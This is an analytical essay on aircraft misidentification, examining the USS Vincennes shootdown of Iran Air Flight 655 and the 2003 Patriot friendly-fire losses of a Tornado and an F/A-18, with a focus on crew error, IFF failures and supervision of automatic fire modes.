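Crews can use a count of aircraft still in the air to correct their initial estimate of how likely an unknown track is to be friendly, which they cannot do with IFF. If 14 aircraft took off and 12 have landed, two are still out unless they have landed elsewhere. If two unknown tracks then approach the carrier, the crew should suspect that they are those two aircraft. The count has to come from the carrier, whose crew knows which aircraft have landed, and it has to include aircraft that have changed missions. Ideally, someone updates it after every landing. If the air-warfare coordinator first asks for the count when a possible missile is already inbound, a missile flying at 300 m/s gets 3 km closer during a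 ten-second exchange.

A track labelled "unknown" is one that nobody has identified, possibly because the ship's equipment has failed, so the label is not evidence that the track is hostile. Before an operator changes the label to "hostile", someone should be able to name a sign of an attack other than a missing IFF reply. Very fast missiles may leave no time to discuss this, so the captain needs to decide beforehand which signs will be enough when IFF is known to be faulty.

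A second unit can help only if it has separate information. The friendly markings that the military lawyer saw suggest that someone else in the strike group had a better identification than Gettysburg did. But another ship may be displaying the cruiser's own track, received over Link 16. If that ship answers "unknown" because it is repeating Gettysburg's label, it has not confirmed anything. The cruiser's crew therefore needs to ask what the other ship's own sensors show.

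## Identifying an aircraft when the display and the crew disagree

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. They had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Their equipment worked, unlike the faulty equipment that misled the crew of Gettysburg, and their radar had tracked the aircraft correctly from take-off.

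Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. The U.S. Department of Defense released his report that August with comments from General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They agreed on what the ship's tapes had recorded but not on which of the crew's mistakes had mattered.

### From take-off to the order to fire

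The flight left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. By then, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. In the table, times are Zulu, ranges are in nautical miles from Vincennes, and heights come from the ship's tapes.

| Zulu time | Range | Recorded height | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Vincennes detected the aircraft, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
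| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor had checked the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The ship sent its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reported a military IFF code and an F-14; a gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship told its commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
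| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain held his fire, and a fire-control radar illuminated the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | The frigate USS Sides sent a last warning; reports of a descent followed |
| 06:54 | 12 to 8 | 12,370 to 13,500 ft | The captain ordered the shot, and two missiles hit |

About seven minutes passed between detecting the aircraft and destroying it. According to Fogarty, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire only 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. Crowe puts the firing order at 06:54:05, so Rogers first learned of the possible threat at about 06:50:25, in the same minute that the identification supervisor announced an F-14. He therefore had almost no time to think of the aircraft as merely unidentified.

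The airline schedule could have helped the crew identify Flight 655. Five days earlier, the task force had sent its ships a list of flights, with Flight 655 leaving at 09:50 local time, or 06:20 Zulu. It took off 27 minutes late. Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* (2018) that the sailor who checked the list found no such flight, and blames the dark compartment, the delay and a difference in time zones. Iranian time was three and a half hours ahead of Zulu, but the clock times in Cox's account are only three hours ahead. If the ship kept that time, its clocks showed 09:47 at take-off. A sailor who forgot to convert would then have found a flight due in three minutes, and one who converted correctly would have found a flight 27 minutes overdue. Either result was a reason to suspect an airliner. Finding no flight listed for that time would not have ruled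 out an airliner, because flights leave late.

The crew also read too much into the pilot's silence. Fogarty's summary lists five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, while Cox lists seven and three. Civil radios do not cover the military frequency, and by 06:52 the crew was using it to address an "Iranian F-14", a call that no airline pilot would have answered. On the civil frequency, the ship called an "unknown aircraft" at a stated course, speed and position, so the pilot, while climbing and talking to controllers, had to work out that the message was for him. Fogarty thought that he was probably not listening to that frequency. He recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's IFF code, which a pilot can check at once.

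### The tapes and the reports

Navy analysts copied the tapes from the ship's radar, command-and-decision and weapons computers. The head of the group said the data was among the best they had ever worked with. The table shows this data alongside what operators reported at the time or told investigators later.

| | Recorded data | Operators' reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Only Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100 |
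| Height | Climbing throughout | Descending; 7,800 ft in the ship's own report after the shot |
| Speed in the last minute | 380 to 385 knots | 445 or 450 knots |
| Path | Inside its airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre line | Veering into an attack position |

Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew of USS Sides independently remembered a climbing aircraft with a civil code, which supports the data on the tapes.

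It is harder to establish what people said. Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, notes that nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits and that analysts could not recover what the captain and his senior officers had called up on their displays.

Dotterway compared 18 remembered heights with the recorded ones. Of the eight from 06:52 or earlier, six were within 2,000 feet of the recorded height. Of the ten from the last two minutes, only one was that close, and the other nine were too low. Several operators remembered exactly 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Some witnesses probably remembered a true reading and placed it too early. That helps explain their testimony, but it does not explain why the captain heard before he fired that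 the aircraft was descending.

### A code from the wrong aircraft

The ship received IFF replies in two ways. The automatic system sent queries and attached the replies to tracks, and for this track it recorded only the civil code. The identification supervisor could also send queries by hand with a device called the remote control indicator. This device picked up replies from a particular distance, called the range gate, which did not move with the aircraft.

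According to Fogarty's reconstruction, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the airliner flew about 5 miles towards the ship, while the gate stayed over the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query. The supervisor saw code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and took it for the airliner's reply.

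A transponder reply from the ground at Bandar Abbas, some 87 km away, could have reached the ship that morning because a layer of air close to the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them well beyond the horizon. Normally the ship would have been out of range. By the horizon formula given earlier, an antenna 30 m high can receive signals from a transponder 3 m above the ground at up to about 30 km.

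The explanation fits the recorded button presses and the weather, but nobody has established which aircraft replied. Time reported in 1988 that sources suspected a C-130 transport, but objected that a C-130's signal should differ from an F-14's. Fogarty left open whether the aircraft was a C-130, an F-4 or an F-14.

The crew had a chance to catch the mistake. After the announcement, another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, but the F-14 label remained. Crowe argued that the error was not critical, because a civil code proves little and the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft in the same way. But the identification also reached the admiral commanding the task force, who had no usable data link to check it. The first reason he gave for agreeing to the engagement was that Vincennes had identified an F-14.

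### Where the descent came from

The captain and his senior officers watched four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude in real time. To get the altitude, an operator had to select the track and read a number on a small display at the console. The number did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the operator had to remember an earlier reading or wait for the next one.

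This design made the mistake easier to make but does not fully explain it. According to Crist, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing about 1,000 feet per mile, but it actually rose from 11,230 feet at 16 miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles. At the reported rate of descent, it would have been at about 5,000 feet at 10 miles. One look at the readout would have revealed the difference, and Crist faulted the captain's air-warfare adviser for not checking it.

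Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had called out ranges that others took for heights, or had confused the two numbers himself. The reported rate of descent fits this explanation. If a listener hears ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles as thousands of feet, the aircraft seems to lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator also remembered a height of 10,000 feet at 10 miles. The explanation is unproven and does not account for the reports of higher speed, but it requires only an ordinary mistake.

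Rogers offered a different explanation in interviews with Dotterway. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner's track 4474, while Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and did not alert the operators. The number 4474 then went to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman, and other ships relayed its track to Vincennes. Near the 20-mile point, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number, got the A-6's data and reported a fast, descending aircraft.

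Cox accepts Rogers's account that track number 4474 passed from one aircraft to another, and the tapes partly support it. At 06:52 someone on Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was then 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. At least one operator therefore called up the wrong aircraft, and its speed was close to the 445 and 450 knots that others remembered. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link, but he had looked for two aircraft sharing the number 4131, not for a reassignment of 4474.

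The timing counts against the theory as a full explanation. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. In Crowe's chronology, the coordinator began reporting a descent just after that, when an operator who typed 4474 would not have found the A-6. The old number could have produced one false report and the idea of a high speed, but it is unlikely to have produced the series of reports that followed.

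Dotterway's statistics add little to the case, and the five-second selection on the tape is better evidence. After she removed the remembered heights that agreed with the tapes, the correlation between height and time strengthened from -0.49 to -0.84. Most of the remaining points were low and late, so they were almost bound to show a steeper descent.

### The view from USS Sides

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, and its less advanced radar showed the same climb. Its operators read civil codes beginning with 67. One of them recognised a "Haj flight", the crews' name for this regular service. He and a colleague remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. An observer described people in the compartment growing excited and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

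Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, decided that the aircraft was no threat. According to Fogarty, he considered how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. Most of these reasons would apply equally to a harmless fighter. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner and did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Carlson did not learn until minutes after the shootdown that his own specialists had identified the commercial transponder, so on Sides too the correct identification may not have reached the captain in time.

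The comparison shows that a crew could recognise the airliner from the available data. It is less useful for judging the two captains, because nobody was attacking Sides, the aircraft was not flying towards it, and Carlson did not have to decide whether to fire.

### Whether Aegis called it an airliner

The public record does not support the common account that the computer correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overruled it. An operator first labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" under a standing procedure when the aircraft crossed the coast. After the IFF report, the crew entered it as an F-14, and an operator attached that name to the track on the large screen. Nothing in the released report shows that the system or an operator ever marked the track as civilian.

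The system did hold data consistent with an airliner: a civil code, a steady climb and a course inside an airway. Its radar could not measure the size of an aircraft. The released report omits the doctrine statements that were active that morning, so we cannot be certain that none of them produced a civilian label. But if one had, Fogarty would have had to explain why the crew rejected it, and he discusses no such rejection.

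Within weeks, *The system that brought down flight 655* (Harper's, 1988) made the opposite simplification. It blamed Aegis itself for mistaking an Airbus for a much smaller F-14 and for miscalculating its height. The tapes show that Aegis did not miscalculate the height, and people, not the system, made the identification.

At about 06:51, one officer saw that the aircraft was climbing slowly, jumped up and told Rogers, correctly, that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label on the screen did not change.

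### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists to explain why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The specialists thought that the tactical information coordinator, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously made new information fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

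The conditions were stressful. The crew had never been in combat, guns were firing, and the hard turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor. By the end the coordinator was shouting. But the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and they inferred the distortion largely from the mismatch it was supposed to explain. Fogarty's own suggestion, that range and height were mixed up, would explain some of the same evidence. Time also reported suspicions in Washington that the talk of human error was meant to protect Aegis from criticism. Even if that was the motive, it would not discredit the recorded climb, which the crew of Sides also saw.

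Expectation explains more than stress alone because it accounts for why the crew's mistakes favoured a hostile identification. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and another American cruiser had warned one away the day before. Intelligence had predicted an attack over the holiday weekend of 4 July. Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April, and the attack on USS Stark had happened little more than a year earlier. Some of the crew later remembered hearing "F-14" or "possible F-4" at 06:47. If they remembered correctly, they were already expecting a fighter three minutes before the false IFF report.

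The list of reasons that Rogers gave for firing shows how this worked. Fifteen are legible in the released report. Five are about the general situation, such as the holiday warning and the fighters at Bandar Abbas, and one is that nobody could identify the aircraft by sight. The other nine concern the aircraft itself. Three were wrong: the military code, the descent and the apparent turn to attack. The remaining six were that it

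- did not answer;
- was off the centre line of its airway;
- was lower than most airliners;
- was speeding up;
- was heading towards the ship;
- had no detectable radar.

All six also fit an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas. An airliner carries a weather radar, so the last should have counted slightly in favour of a fighter, but neither Vincennes nor the two frigates with it picked up the Airbus's radar. Speed was no better guide, since Fogarty gives 350 to 370 knots for a climbing Airbus and 350 to 400 for an F-14 on patrol.

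A crew that judges normal traffic by its radio challenges may also underestimate how many airliners are nearby. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. From these figures alone, a crew might conclude that an aircraft worth warning was about 60 times as likely to be military as commercial. Yet at least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. Most gave the ships no reason to call, so they made little impression on the crews.

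Repetition also made the false report of a descent more convincing. Three other people supported the coordinator's report, but Crowe doubted that they had reached it independently. Suppose that an operator reports a descent in 80% of real descents and 20% of climbs, and that a climb is ten times as likely beforehand. One report raises the chance of a descent from 9% to 29%. Four independent reports would raise it to 96%, but if three people merely repeat the first report, the chance stays at 29%. On a crowded voice circuit, the captain could not easily tell independent reports from repeated ones.

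### The captain and the organisation of his ship

Carlson became Rogers's best-known critic. He wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine that other officers called Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint "was not her long suit" (Los Angeles Times, *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*). He also argued that the ship had probably provoked the battle with the gunboats (Stars and Stripes, *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends*, 1989).

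Cox partly supports this criticism. Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role. That morning he moved his ship 50 miles from its station, and a superior countermanded the move. After the Iranians fired near his helicopter, which Cox thinks was probably a warning, he turned back at full speed and entered Iranian waters against standing orders. The released report left out the ship's position in Iranian waters, and Crowe told the press that it had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. A Newsweek investigation accused the government of a cover-up and a secret naval war, according to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists.

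These facts weaken Crowe's claim that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had started the surface fight. They also help to explain why Rogers was in a gun battle under an airway with little attention to spare. They do not explain the false reports about the aircraft's IFF signal and its descent, which came from other people. Rogers also did not act like a captain eager to shoot at aircraft. When his adviser asked to fire with the aircraft 20 miles away, he waited because the crew had detected no fighter radar. On arriving in the Gulf, he had called Iran "a low-level threat", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ship's Captain Discounted Threat on Arrival in Gulf*.

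Crowe defends Rogers mainly on the grounds that he had little time. An Iranian aircraft with Maverick missiles could attack from up to 13 miles away, so at 10 miles Rogers had already waited longer than was safe. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within 2 miles, which would have taken another 76 seconds at 380 knots, though the ship would have needed some of that time to fire. Cox writes that there was no intelligence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with air-to-surface missiles, only an assessment that it might have. Rogers could not assume the best, but his deadline was based on a missile that Iran's F-14s may never have been able to carry.

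Rogers had organised his watch in a way that left nobody free to check the aircraft's identity. For the Gulf, he had placed his best air-warfare officer beside him as adviser, and a less experienced officer who had not completed his qualification took over as the ship's air-warfare coordinator. The adviser also had to report to the task force by radio on both the air and surface battles, which Fogarty found reduced the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft himself. The tactical information coordinator thought the new coordinator was weak and began to take the lead. So many people were using the main voice circuit that it deteriorated, and the crew had to switch between two circuits.

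Crist thought that the reorganisation had in effect removed a double check, though he considered it a sound decision that Rogers could not have expected to fail in this way. Dotterway similarly uses control theory to argue that the team lacked negative feedback, meaning information that corrects an error before it grows. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, also places the shootdown among failures of control in large military systems. These organisational explanations are compatible with explanations based on stress or expectation. People under pressure will sometimes misread a number, and the mistake can reach the captain if nobody else has the time and standing to question it.

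These findings did not end anyone's career. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure for passing on information without checking it, but Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. At the report's release, Carlucci acknowledged the mistakes but said they were neither critical nor negligent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

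### How far the crew distrusted the machine

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data in his command-and-decision system, he "might not have engaged". Crowe thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have decided the outcome, but Crist thought it may have been pivotal. The order of events partly supports both views. Rogers announced his intention to fire at 06:51, before any report of a descent that the investigators accepted he had heard. But he held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, and gave the order only after hearing that it was descending.

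Correct data might still have left Rogers in doubt. Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still have dived to attack. The crew had also assumed from the start that the aircraft was hostile until something proved otherwise. A climb and a civil code could make an airliner more likely, but could not prove that the aircraft wasn't hostile. Rogers would still have had to make the decision himself, but a steady climb on his screen and no F-14 label would have given him much better reason to keep waiting.

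The evidence that anyone preferred people to the machine comes mainly from the adviser, who told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. He had not looked at the display, so he never compared it with what people told him. The identification supervisor made the opposite mistake, trusting a machine too readily by accepting a reply on his device without checking where its range gate was.

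Telling the crew to trust Aegis would not have been enough either. The consoles showed the correct altitude, but the large screen in front of the captain, also part of Aegis, labelled the aircraft "F-14" because an operator had typed that in. Crowe recommended that the adviser or the air-warfare coordinator confirm any important report that changes the picture just before the captain fires. On Vincennes, they would only have had to read the altitude on the console in front of them.

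## Supervising automatic fire and stopping it

On Vincennes, the captain had to order the shot. When a system fires automatically, nobody gives that order, and the crew's remaining task is to notice a wrong engagement and stop it in time. This went badly for the US Army during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when its Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. A Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado based on what its computer showed. An officer seems to have accidentally set off the automatic shot that hit the F/A-18.

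### Watching instead of operating

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. Patriot's semi-automatic mode matches step five, and its automatic mode matches step six.

The operator's work differs greatly between these neighbouring steps. Automatic mode does not wait for a distracted or unsure operator, so the operator must already be alert and know what is in the sky when a wrong track appears. Hawley and colleagues describe this knowledge as seeing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. They warn that operators who only supervise tend to lose both this knowledge and their skill.

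John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years when he published *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He recalls that after the shootdowns a general asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Patriot crews rarely fired during the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, put the number of Patriot units at 60 and the length of the campaign at 30 days. In that time, crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. If every unit kept watch throughout, in eight-hour shifts, there were 5,400 watches. That averages one engagement in about 490 watches, and one wrong engagement in 2,700. At that rate, a supervisor whose main job is to stop wrong shots could serve for years without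 seeing one.

Hawley argues that sustained attention is hard and stressful, and that long periods without a failure make operators check less. He draws on general research about people and automation and gives no measurements of how quickly a Patriot crew's attention declines. His claim that attention declines is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much it declines.

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to find out what has gone wrong. Scharre writes that the Apollo 13 astronauts and their ground controllers took 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings, although the astronauts had heard a bang and felt the spacecraft jolt. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute and no similar physical warning.

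### A firing mode designed for nuclear war

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's designers had adapted its automatic engagement logic from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer largely controlled the battle. Its targets would have been nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning fighters. In a nuclear war, commanders would also have accepted a high risk of mistakes to stop a warhead.

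Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, where the radar picture is more ambiguous, but its automatic mode remained mostly all or nothing. Hawley writes that it has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence an engagement without taking over completely. From his account, a crew can choose the mode, make the launchers ready or keep them on standby, halt an engagement, and abort a missile in flight. These actions allow or prevent a shot but don't help the computer handle an ambiguous track better.

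The Army knew of the danger early. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies that Hawley worked on found its logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not cope reliably with unusual situations. Crews were initially instructed not to use automatic mode. From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in the results led to complacency, although researchers have disputed how many Scuds Patriot destroyed. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

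More warnings came from exercises. A military spokesperson quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* said that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000, and that another exercise in April 2002 included simulated engagements of friendly forces.

### The Tornado: a crew accepts a false missile

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 23:48 Zulu on 22 March 2003, early on 23 March local time. Scharre and some other later writers give the date as 24 March. The British inquiry's findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

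The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, coming directly at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and launched in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The aircraft's pilot and navigator died instantly.

Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but uses the word to mean that the battery was working apart from its battalion. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of friendly air traffic. The crew also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition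 aircraft used and that might have identified the Tornado.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's own IFF equipment had failed, most likely because it had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any queries during the mission.

The Army had programmed Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile to cover the many types in use around the world, so it was very broad. The inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) points out that a narrow description can miss a real missile, but in this war it would probably have done no harm. According to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons, which would mean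 that every warning of one was false.

The British findings show that the three safeguards that failed in the shootdown (the computer's classification, IFF and the human operator) were not independent, contrary to Scharre's description. The missing IFF reply was one of the conditions for classifying the track as a missile, and an encrypted reply would have prevented that classification. A crew that took the missing reply as confirmation of the missile symbol would have counted the same fault twice.

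Invented rates can illustrate what an independent operator could have added. Suppose one flight in 500 briefly matches the missile's profile and one in 50 has a dead transponder, so that both happen on one flight in 25,000. Over the war's 41,000 coalition sorties, the system would then mistake an average of 1.6 aircraft for missiles. If operators approve every shot, they fire on all of these aircraft, but if they approve one in ten, the average falls to 0.16.

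This crew could have refused the shot just by waiting. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that believes a missile is coming at it will also see waiting as the dangerous choice.

### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado, commanders tried to add a check. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look before any shot. While the launchers were on standby, the system could track and classify targets but could not fire. The effect of making them ready again depended on the mode:

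| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No shot | A person must approve each shot |
| Automatic mode | No shot | The system fires unless a person stops it |

With launchers on standby, both modes produce the same result, so nothing in a quiet battery's behaviour reminded its supervisors which mode it was in. An officer who had semi-automatic mode in mind would think of switching the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, but in automatic mode it released the shot.

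On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The sequence below combines Hawley's account with US Central Command's official summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile to a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile.
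2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending.
3. The matching reports made operators at all three places more confident.
4. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the command centre, gave the order: "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged without a further order.
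6. The interceptor reached the place where the missile should have been, searched with its own radar seeker and found an F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

If that account is right, the standby setting prevented an immediate shot at the false track and gave someone time for a second look. But the tactical director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so an order meant to prepare for a decision to fire led directly to a launch. This qualifies Scharre's statement that people were in the loop for both shootdowns. By his own detailed account, the second battery was in automatic fire, and the only human approval before launch was an order that the director did not understand to be an approval.

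Commanders could also have kept the second look by having the batteries switch to semi-automatic mode before the launchers became ready. The system would then have prepared the shot and waited. The display could also have made the consequence plain, as could the wording of the order, for example if the director had been required to say "ready, automatic fire".

The accounts differ on two important points. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. If the director knowingly ordered a launch, the main cause was a shared mistake about the target, and confusion about the mode mattered little. Central Command may have called the order to make ready a launch order because it led to a launch, but this isn't clear from its summary as reported. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary also included a finding, without details,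 that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures.

The accounts also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command says both batteries detected the aircraft and mistook it for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track, and that the F/A-18 happened to be where the interceptor searched. In either case, the second report was not fully independent, because two radars of the same type, running the same software near each other, can produce the same error.

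Hawley's version explains more because it accounts for a shot that nobody meant to fire. He also led the Army's later study of vigilance among Patriot crews, but he wrote his account 14 years after the event. Scharre's account matches Hawley's but relies partly on correspondence with him, so it is not independent confirmation.

No public account gives the time between the first report and the launch. After the launch, the director could still have aborted the missile. An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done as the Army trained them and probably did not know that an aircraft was there. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. It had also found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived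 Self-Defense'* (2004).

### Two wrong engagements out of 11

Hawley writes that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic-missile engagements in the war were friendly fire. The total is right, but the description is not. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of real ballistic missiles and, separately, two firings at coalition aircraft. The 11 are therefore all of Patriot's engagements, and the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. The share of mistakes depends on which engagements are counted:

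| What is counted | Total | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engagements | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Engagements of tracks classified as ballistic missiles | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 2 | 0.005% |

Army investigators called the 18% figure "unacceptable", according to Scharre. It measures how often a Patriot shot was a mistake. A pilot would care more about the last row, which works out at one loss in 20,500 flights. Both figures are based on only two events, so one more or one fewer would have changed either by about half.

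An earlier Army report gave the same number of successes, listing 23 Iraqi missile launches and nine intercepts, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). The Defense Science Board found that only nine missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, so the other 14 launches were not necessarily Patriot failures. The Board judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably so.

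The count also leaves out close calls. On 25 March, a Patriot battery locked its radar on an American F-16, and the pilot, warned by his equipment, fired on the battery and destroyed it, according to Bode and Watts. The Defense Science Board counts this as a third friendly-fire incident, but it is not one of the 11 engagements because Patriot did not fire.

### The changes after 2003

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed "very poorly", as it had in exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units could not combine their tracks into a shared picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a war with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

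The board recommended repairing IFF, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and cockpits to warn of every kind of IFF failure. These measures could prevent a false track or help a crew recognise one, without relying on a supervisor to catch the mistake in the last minute.

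Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, began requiring its specific approval for every engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile may arrive before the approval does. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested against one. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held this authority.

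The Army also added oversight to its chain of command and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers the most important change to be the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. Yet he reports that operators still made similar mistakes in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no numbers, so his account does not show whether such mistakes had become rarer.

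### Whether a poorly trained crew leaves the machine in charge

Hawley concludes from this history that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The crew can intervene but does not know when it should.

The Tornado case supports his argument. In semi-automatic mode the crew could refuse to fire, but their approval added nothing to the computer's judgement. It is less clear whether they were inadequately trained. The press report in the AI Incident Database calls them inexperienced, and Scharre's book *Army of None*, which Bode and Watts quote, says that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The British inquiry describes the crew as fully trained, but adds that their training had not concentrated on the threat from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Army's course had therefore not prepared them for this decision,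 even though they had completed it.

The distinction matters because Hawley's claim could become circular. If every crew that misses a mistake counts as inadequately trained, no evidence could contradict him. A fair test would have to define adequate training first and then compare how often different crews refuse false targets. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

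The F/A-18 case fits his claim less well. A fully automatic system would have fired as soon as it classified the false track. In this case, people had put the launchers on standby, and the system fired only after a person made them ready. The director had control over the shot but misunderstood what the order would do. Practice with the modes might have corrected that misunderstanding, but more practice in judging radar tracks would not have.

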